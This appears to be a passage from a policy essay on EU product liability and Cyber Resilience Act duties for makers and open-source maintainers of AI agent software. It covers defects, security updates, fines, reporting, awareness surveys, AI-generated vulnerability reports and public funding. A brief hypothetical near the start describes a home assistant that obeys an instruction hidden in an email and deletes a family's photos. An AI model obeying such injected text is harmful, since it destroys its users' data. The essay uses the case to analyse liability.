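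The applicants in the Utrecht case probably have no claim under the Directive either, because recital 24 excludes claims based only on a breach of privacy or discrimination. They would have to seek compensation under the GDPR, unless the leak caused a recognised psychological illness. The Directive is better suited to cases like that of a home assistant that follows an instruction in an email and deletes a family's photo archive.

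A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements, so the CRA can help determine what counts as a defect. If a claimant shows that a product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question, the court presumes that the product is defective. A missing confirmation step could therefore matter in both CRA enforcement and a family's lawsuit over its photos.

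The attacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person if a defect contributed to the damage. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence is weak for prompt injection, which the industry has known about since 2022, but it might work for a new kind of attack.

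### Missing security updates

Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when they placed the product on the market. They lose this defence if the defect results from a lack of software updates that were needed to maintain safety and were within their control. Suppose the home assistant's maker finds a reliable way to stop deletion attacks in 2028 but gives it only to buyers of the new version. A customer whose old version then deletes the photos has a good case. The case is much weaker if the maker supplied the update but the customer never installed it.

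The Directive does not itself require anyone to supply updates, and its time limits differ from the CRA's. A manufacturer may stop providing security updates after a five-year support period, but an injured person can generally sue until ten years after the product went on the market. It is unclear whether a manufacturer that stops after year five is liable for an attack in year seven. The lawful end of support, stated clearly at the time of sale, affects what customers can expect, but the manufacturer could often still send an update, which suggests that the missing update was within its control.

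Records made for the CRA may become evidence in such a case. Under the CRA, reporting a vulnerability does not by itself increase liability, but the underlying facts can still be used in court. Under the Directive, courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. That evidence could include an engineer's message that a fix can wait until the next release, which could be decisive. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises companies to find out now where they keep information on testing, cybersecurity and updates, and warns that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers.

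### Free components and the integrator's liability

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so the volunteer in Ghent is not liable under it if the file-reading library destroys a customer's data. Under recital 15, a manufacturer that builds such a library into a commercial product can be liable for the library's defects. The manufacturer cannot pass the claim on to the volunteer under the Directive.

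If a company supplies the component commercially, the injured person can sue both the company and the product's maker. A maker that pays may then seek recourse from the supplier. Software suppliers that are micro or small enterprises can ask the maker to waive that right in their contract, and the Directive makes the waiver effective.

The position of companies that give a framework away is less certain, because the Directive has no category for stewards. Recital 14 treats software as commercial if people pay for it with money or with personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving the software. It does not mention earning money from other services, which suggests that a framework like LangChain's is exempt. But the recital's express assurance about free software covers only non-profit organisations, and a claimant could argue that a start-up which publishes a framework to attract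 paying customers acts commercially. A steward under the CRA therefore may not be exempt from product liability.

### National laws behind schedule

The Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026. Many were late in preparing them. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other countries had draft legislation, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

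National laws will also differ in places. Finland will still deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. The Finnish and Swedish drafts make it easier for claimants to rely on a presumption in technically complex cases, although Reed Smith questions whether the Directive allows this. That presumption could matter a lot for agents, since a family can hardly work out why a model deleted their photos.

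If a country misses the deadline, an injured person normally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a company. The court must apply existing national law and interpret it in line with the Directive as far as the law's wording permits. A manufacturer based in a late country can still face the new rules elsewhere, because EU rules on cross-border claims usually apply the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was on sale there. If the Lisbon company sells an agent to consumers in Hungary, a customer living there can generally sue under Hungary's new law, even if Portugal has missed the deadline.

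## Effects on small maintainers

The volunteer in Ghent who maintains the file-reading library has no duties under the CRA, and no authority can fine them under it. But many of the forty companies that build the library into their products will want the volunteer's help in meeting their own duties, so the CRA can still create work for maintainers like this one.

### What four small publishers must do

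This section uses four publishers of agent software as examples. An unpaid individual gives away a tool library. A sole trader sells an extended edition of a tool library. A five-person start-up publishes a free framework and sells a separate edition that customers install. A small registered association employs a developer to maintain a free tool library that companies use in their products.

| Publisher | Duties since 11 September 2026 | Duties from 11 December 2027 | Highest possible fine |
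|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid individual | None | None | None |
| Sole trader | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents in the paid edition, and inform users | All the manufacturer's duties for the paid edition | €15 million |
| Five-person start-up | The same for its paid edition | All the manufacturer's duties for the paid edition, and probably a steward's duties for the free framework | €15 million for the paid edition, nothing as a steward |
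| Small association | None | A steward's duties, including reports of exploited vulnerabilities, because its developer works on the code | None |

Reporting is a fairly small task for a sole trader. Fermigier counts about twenty fields on the form. Thompson mentions thirty in a podcast interview, *CRA vulnerability reporting with Daniel Thompson* (Bressers, 2026), but still considers the duty manageable. Thompson runs a CRA compliance business and so has little to gain from understating the work involved.

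The duties that start in December 2027 are much heavier. The sole trader must assess risks, write technical documentation and, in most cases, supply security updates for five years, even if the edition sells badly. Small and very small businesses may use a simplified form for the documentation. If closing the business will leave the sole trader unable to comply, Article 13(23) requires them to tell the authorities and, as far as possible, the users before it closes.

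The unpaid individual might still worry about being sued by a company that used the library. In a February 2025 mailing-list exchange that tobie quotes, Jordan Maris, a policy analyst at the Open Source Initiative, wrote that EU liability law would certainly not allow such a lawsuit against individual developers outside the CRA's scope, but was unsure about national law. National laws are often lenient towards people who give things away; in Germany, a donor is generally liable only for intent or gross negligence.

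### Fines under Article 64

Fines can reach €15 million for breaches of the essential cybersecurity requirements or of Articles 13 and 14, which contain most of the manufacturer's duties, including reporting. For a business, the maximum is 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Breaches of various other duties carry fines of up to €10 million or 2%, and giving authorities misleading information carries fines of up to €5 million or 1%. *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026), a Linux Foundation survey report, mistakenly puts Articles 13 and 14 in the €10 million group.

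The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of annual turnover, whichever is higher, even for the smallest manufacturers. The AI Act uses the lower amount for small and medium-sized companies. For a sole trader with a turnover of €40,000, 2.5% is €1,000, so the maximum is €15 million. A fine near that maximum would be unlawful, because penalties must be proportionate and authorities must consider the breach's gravity and duration and the company's size and market share. An order to stop selling the product could easily hurt a one-product business more than a fine.

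Under Article 64(10), authorities cannot fine a microenterprise or small enterprise for missing the 24-hour deadline for an early warning. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A sole trader who confirms an attack on Friday evening and files the early warning and the full notification together on Monday afternoon has broken the law but cannot be fined for it. Authorities could still fine them for missing the 72-hour deadline for the full notification or for never sending the final report.

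A five-person start-up may not count as small, because the EU Regulation uses the usual EU rules on partner and linked enterprises to measure staff and finances. If a large technology company buys the start-up, the start-up must include its new owner's figures and loses the exemption.

Stewards are exempt from all the CRA's fines, but the first published version of the Regulation mistakenly exempted them and small companies only from the fines in paragraphs 3 to 9 of Article 64. The fines for reporting failures are in paragraph 2. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) changed the exemption to cover paragraphs 2 to 9. Some online copies, such as Prighter's *Chapter 7*, still have the old wording, so a steward who reads one could wrongly conclude that a late report might lead to a fine of millions.

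Article 64 is not among the provisions that apply early, so it probably does not apply before 11 December 2027. ComplexDiscovery interprets the Regulation the same way, but no authority has confirmed it. Member states can generally punish breaches of EU law under their own legislation, so one with a suitable law could conceivably impose a penalty before that date. An authority could hardly use Article 64 to fine a manufacturer for sending a report three days late in 2026. A report still missing in December 2027 is a harder case, because the authority could argue that the breach is continuing.

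### Pressure from companies that use the code

Integrators do not have to check components or share fixes until December 2027, so most of the expected pressure on maintainers is still a prediction. Some of it, however, continues practices that predate the CRA.

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) will probably make security questionnaires to open-source maintainers more common. Only 34% of the manufacturers in Lawson's survey regularly assessed the security practices of their open-source components, and the easiest way for the others to start is to send the maintainer a form. In January 2022, after attackers had exploited a flaw in the logging library Log4j, a large company sent a list of questions to Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, and asked for answers within 24 hours. Curl does not use Log4j, and the company had no contract with Stenberg. If forty companies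 each sent a volunteer maintainer a form that takes an hour to complete, the maintainer would spend a full working week answering them.

Volunteer maintainers can ignore questionnaires about their library, publish one set of answers for everyone, or charge for individual replies. Charging for replies should not make the library commercial as long as the download stays free.

Requests for fixes within days are also likely to increase. In the survey, 23% of manufacturers patched components internally, while 51% relied passively on the original project for security fixes. From December 2027, manufacturers that wait for the project will have to remediate vulnerabilities without delay, and some will press maintainers for quick fixes. The 24-hour deadline gives them no legal reason to do this, because it applies to the report and not to the fix. According to OpenSSF, maintainers at the Prague workshop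 in autumn 2026 asked for reports with enough detail to reproduce the problem, judge its severity and identify the affected versions. Even a company in a hurry saves the maintainer time by sending this information, ideally with a proposed fix.

The CRA's official programme for security attestations does not exist yet, so demands for them are still a prediction. However, a company could already ask a maintainer to sign a private statement that a library is secure. An unpaid maintainer has no reason to sign one, and doing so could create the kind of liability that open-source licences normally exclude.

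Private forks, by contrast, are well documented. A separate 2025 Linux Foundation survey of 236 respondents found that organisations kept an average of 86 private copies of open-source components. Assuming 60 hours of work per copy at $50 an hour, Lawson calculates a cost of $258,000 per release cycle. Organisations with fewer than 250 employees had about seven forks each, at a total cost of $7,350. The survey does not show whether the CRA has led anyone to create more forks. Forks matter to maintainers because improvements made in them often never reach the original project.

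An integrator may also replace a library because only one person maintains it. This too is a prediction, although participants in Prague asked what to do about such components. Lawson's analysis of 12,863 projects could encourage replacement, because projects with contributors from more organisations tended to score better on security practices, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.40 on two measures. The report recommends that companies support the projects they depend on, but a purchasing department could just as easily decide to avoid projects with a single maintainer. The correlation does not show that extra contributors cause better security. Popular projects attract both contributors and people who set up security checks, and the scores measure practices such as having a policy, not the number of flaws in the code.

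Maintainers may also refuse money for fear of being classed as manufacturers. The Commission's guidance on donations and paid support gives most of them little reason to do so, but of 109 non-commercial developers in the survey, 61% were unsure whether the CRA applied to their contributions and 13% believed that it did. Most (58%) planned to carry on as before. The survey does not show that anyone has turned down a sponsor.

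### What the awareness surveys measured

In a survey of 843 respondents, 42% were "not familiar at all" with the CRA and 24% were "slightly familiar". Added together, these results give the most widely quoted figure about the CRA and open source, that 66% of the community is unaware of the law. Muncaster (2026) uses it in the headline of *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*. The figure includes people who had at least heard of the law, and because the question was about familiarity, it does not directly measure readiness.

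The Linux Foundation and OpenSSF ran the survey online in January 2026 and recruited respondents through the foundation's subscribers, partner communities and social media. People who follow an open-source foundation probably know more about the CRA than other programmers, so awareness in the wider industry may be even lower. The share of respondents unfamiliar with the CRA rose four points from 62% a year earlier, but a change of that size could be chance even in random samples this large, and the second survey also reached new audiences. Unfamiliarity was highest in the United States and Canada, at 72%, compared with 62% in Europe.

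The smaller groups who answered questions about their own role provide better evidence of readiness. Of 194 manufacturers, 41% expected to comply fully by December 2027 and 39% did not know when they would. Of 28 stewards, 61% had a security policy for handling reported problems, and half named financial support as one of their main needs. Because there were so few stewards, one organisation's answer changes these percentages by almost four points.

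These answers all predate the Commission's guidance and the start of the reporting duty, so they may already be out of date. There is less evidence from since September. OpenSSF describes a packed room in Prague where people were still working out which vulnerabilities they had to report and how manufacturers' duties differed from stewards'. This suggests that people interested enough to attend were still confused, but OpenSSF did not count how many had received a questionnaire, lost a user or filed a report.

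### AI-generated reports and AI-found flaws

Maintainers were already receiving more vulnerability reports before the CRA applied, largely because of AI. In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that about 20% of that year's security reports to curl were worthless AI-generated text. Only about 5% of all reports had described a real vulnerability. The project received roughly two reports a week, and each usually occupied three or four members of its security team for at least half an hour. Curl stopped paying rewards for reports at the end of January 2026 to remove one incentive for sending bad ones.

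The problem has since changed as AI tools have improved. In the autumn of 2025, a researcher ran AI-based scanners on curl and sent in a list of problems that led to about fifty fixes. By spring 2026, Stenberg said that curl was getting fewer worthless reports but a great many good ones, which took hours of work every day. This is better for curl's users but no easier for its maintainers, who have to fix real flaws rather than just close the reports.

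Figures for open source as a whole are less reliable. Lawson reports that published vulnerabilities across 14,204 projects rose by 394% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, an increase of 101,489. This count must include duplicates, since the CVE catalogue gained only about 48,000 entries in all of 2025. It probably includes the same flaw once for every project it affects. Lawson also reports that the US standards agency NIST received nearly a third more submissions to its vulnerability database over the same period, which is a more plausible measure of the growth in new flaws. Lawson suggests AI scanning, audits prompted by the CRA and wider coverage of projects as causes but cannot separate their effects.

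Comparable figures for agent frameworks are hard to find. Their maintainers probably face at least as much of this, because their code is new, changes every week and attracts researchers who already work with AI.

Reports of unexploited flaws do not start anyone's 24-hour deadline, however many arrive. From December 2027, the CRA could still increase the number of reports that maintainers receive. If thirty of the forty integrators run the same AI scanner on the Ghent library and find the same flaw, each will probably have to tell the volunteer maintainer, unless the flaw is already public. The maintainer could receive thirty reports in a week, perhaps with thirty AI-written fixes that somebody would also have to review.

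### Will fixes and money reach the volunteers?

Optimists point out that individual developers have no formal obligations under the CRA. For this reason, Hansteen (2026), in *What has (can) the EU Cyber Resilience Act done (do) for you?*, rejects predictions that it will end open-source software. Companies that used to take free code and ignore its flaws will have to examine it, tell the maintainer what they find and share the fixes they write. They also have a financial reason to cooperate, because a company that keeps its own patch must adapt it to every new release, whereas the project maintains any patch it accepts. Lawson suggests that the CRA may eventually make contributing to the original project the only financially rational choice. Companies can also pay for this work without making the project commercial.

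Pessimists expect manufacturers' due diligence duties to create paperwork for unpaid maintainers. Compliance also has large fixed costs, which a company with ten thousand customers can spread much more thinly than one with fifty. Of the 54 small and medium-sized manufacturers in the survey, 47% expected to raise prices because of the CRA, and 11% expected to raise them by more than 15%. Large vendors can offer components with a CE marking, a support period and a contract. A cautious integrator may choose those over a volunteer's better library, and its compliance spending will then go to the vendor.

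The two forecasts differ most on what a manufacturer will do when nobody has written a fix for a flaw in a component. Article 13(6) obliges the manufacturer to share a fix only if it has developed one, so a company that waits for someone else to write the fix has nothing to share. Half the manufacturers in the survey were waiting for fixes. On contributing security fixes in future, 39% had not decided and 20% had decided against it. From December 2027 waiting will be riskier, because the manufacturer must deal with the vulnerability in its own product whether or not the component's volunteer maintainer responds. For serious flaws, that should lead more companies to write fixes, and those that change the component's code must then share them.

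The optimists are therefore right about legal duties and probably right about fixes. Their case is weaker on money, because the CRA does not require integrators to pay maintainers. Small companies also save little by giving up private forks, around $7,350 per release cycle. The pessimists' argument about fixed costs is convincing, but it applies mainly to sole traders and start-ups, which must meet the manufacturer's duties themselves. Volunteers can refuse unpaid compliance work, and integrators cannot quickly replace a library built deep into their products.

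### Attestations, toolkits and public money

Security attestations paid for by integrators could replace many separate questionnaires. The European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), published in June, commits the Commission to speeding up the CRA's attestation programmes and creating a voluntary EU assessment framework for open source. The Commission's *Annexes to the Communication from the Commission* (2026) add that it has hired outside help to develop the attestations. NGI Commons' *Digital Commons Policy Summit 2026* (2026) reports that Benjamin Bögel of the Commission still listed the framework among the next steps at a Brussels conference in November 2026.

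If one integrator pays for an assessment of the Ghent library, its thirty-nine competitors can rely on the result for free, so even in a good programme each has a reason to wait for another to pay. An assessor may also need many hours of the volunteer's time unless it can work from the public code and records. Once some libraries have attestations, integrators may treat the others as unsafe. The programme would help volunteers most if integrators shared the cost, paid the maintainer for any time needed and accepted the result in place of their own forms.

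Free toolkits are already available. *Eclipse Foundation Releases Free Toolkit to Help SMEs Prepare* (Loungou, 2026) announced one from the EU-funded OCCTET project on 10 September, the day before the reporting duty began. Its open-source tools help companies identify the components in their software, deal with vulnerabilities and prepare compliance documents. They are useful to sole traders and start-ups, who must do all of these things, but much less useful to volunteers, who have no compliance documents to prepare. Toolkits also help only people who know about them, and in the Linux Foundation survey, 48% of those who answered a question about the foundation's and OpenSSF's own CRA projects had heard of none of them.

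For unpaid maintainers, the most relevant proposal is the Open Source Maintenance Instrument in the June strategy. The European Commission intends it to support the maintenance and security of "essential components" and to enable Europe to fork projects. The strategy's section on open source gives no budget or start date for the Instrument. *Europe turns to Open Source for independence*, a post on dri.es by the founder of the website software Drupal, puts the strategy's total funding for open source, not the Instrument's budget, at around €2 billion over seven years. The next steps Bögel listed in November also did not include the Instrument.

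The Commission plans to measure the Instrument's success by what share of the components on a list of critical EU dependencies receives active support. ENISA is to help draw up that list, so a maintainer's chances of support will depend on whether their library is on it. A widely used tool library could qualify. The strategy also names "agentic frameworks" among the technologies the EU could develop further, though new development is easier to fund than the repair of old code.

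A smaller scheme is closer to starting. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency invested €23 million in more than 60 open-source projects in its first two years, or a little under €400,000 per project, according to Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025). The agency is now preparing a European version with EU co-funding. Its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey* (2026) collected suggestions until 30 November 2026 about which technologies matter and what problems they face. The pilot covers reusable components developed anywhere in the world, but not products tied to a single vendor, so it suits the Ghent library better than a company's visual builder. The survey does not state a budget. Supporters of a full European fund, including GitHub in *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund*, have asked for at least €350 million, or about €50 million a year over the proposed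 seven years.

Meanwhile, an older source of funding, the EU's Next Generation Internet programme, is ending. It has given about €190 million to more than 1,700 projects since 2018, an average of roughly €110,000 each. Its current projects finish by 2027, the year the CRA applies in full. The Commission is continuing parts of the programme as the Open Internet Stack. NLnet, a Dutch foundation, took the first applications for its grant scheme *Restack* (2026) between 3 September and 3 November 2026. The scheme aims to build and expand open internet technology, so a volunteer who needs money only to answer security reports and repair an existing library may find it hard to qualify.
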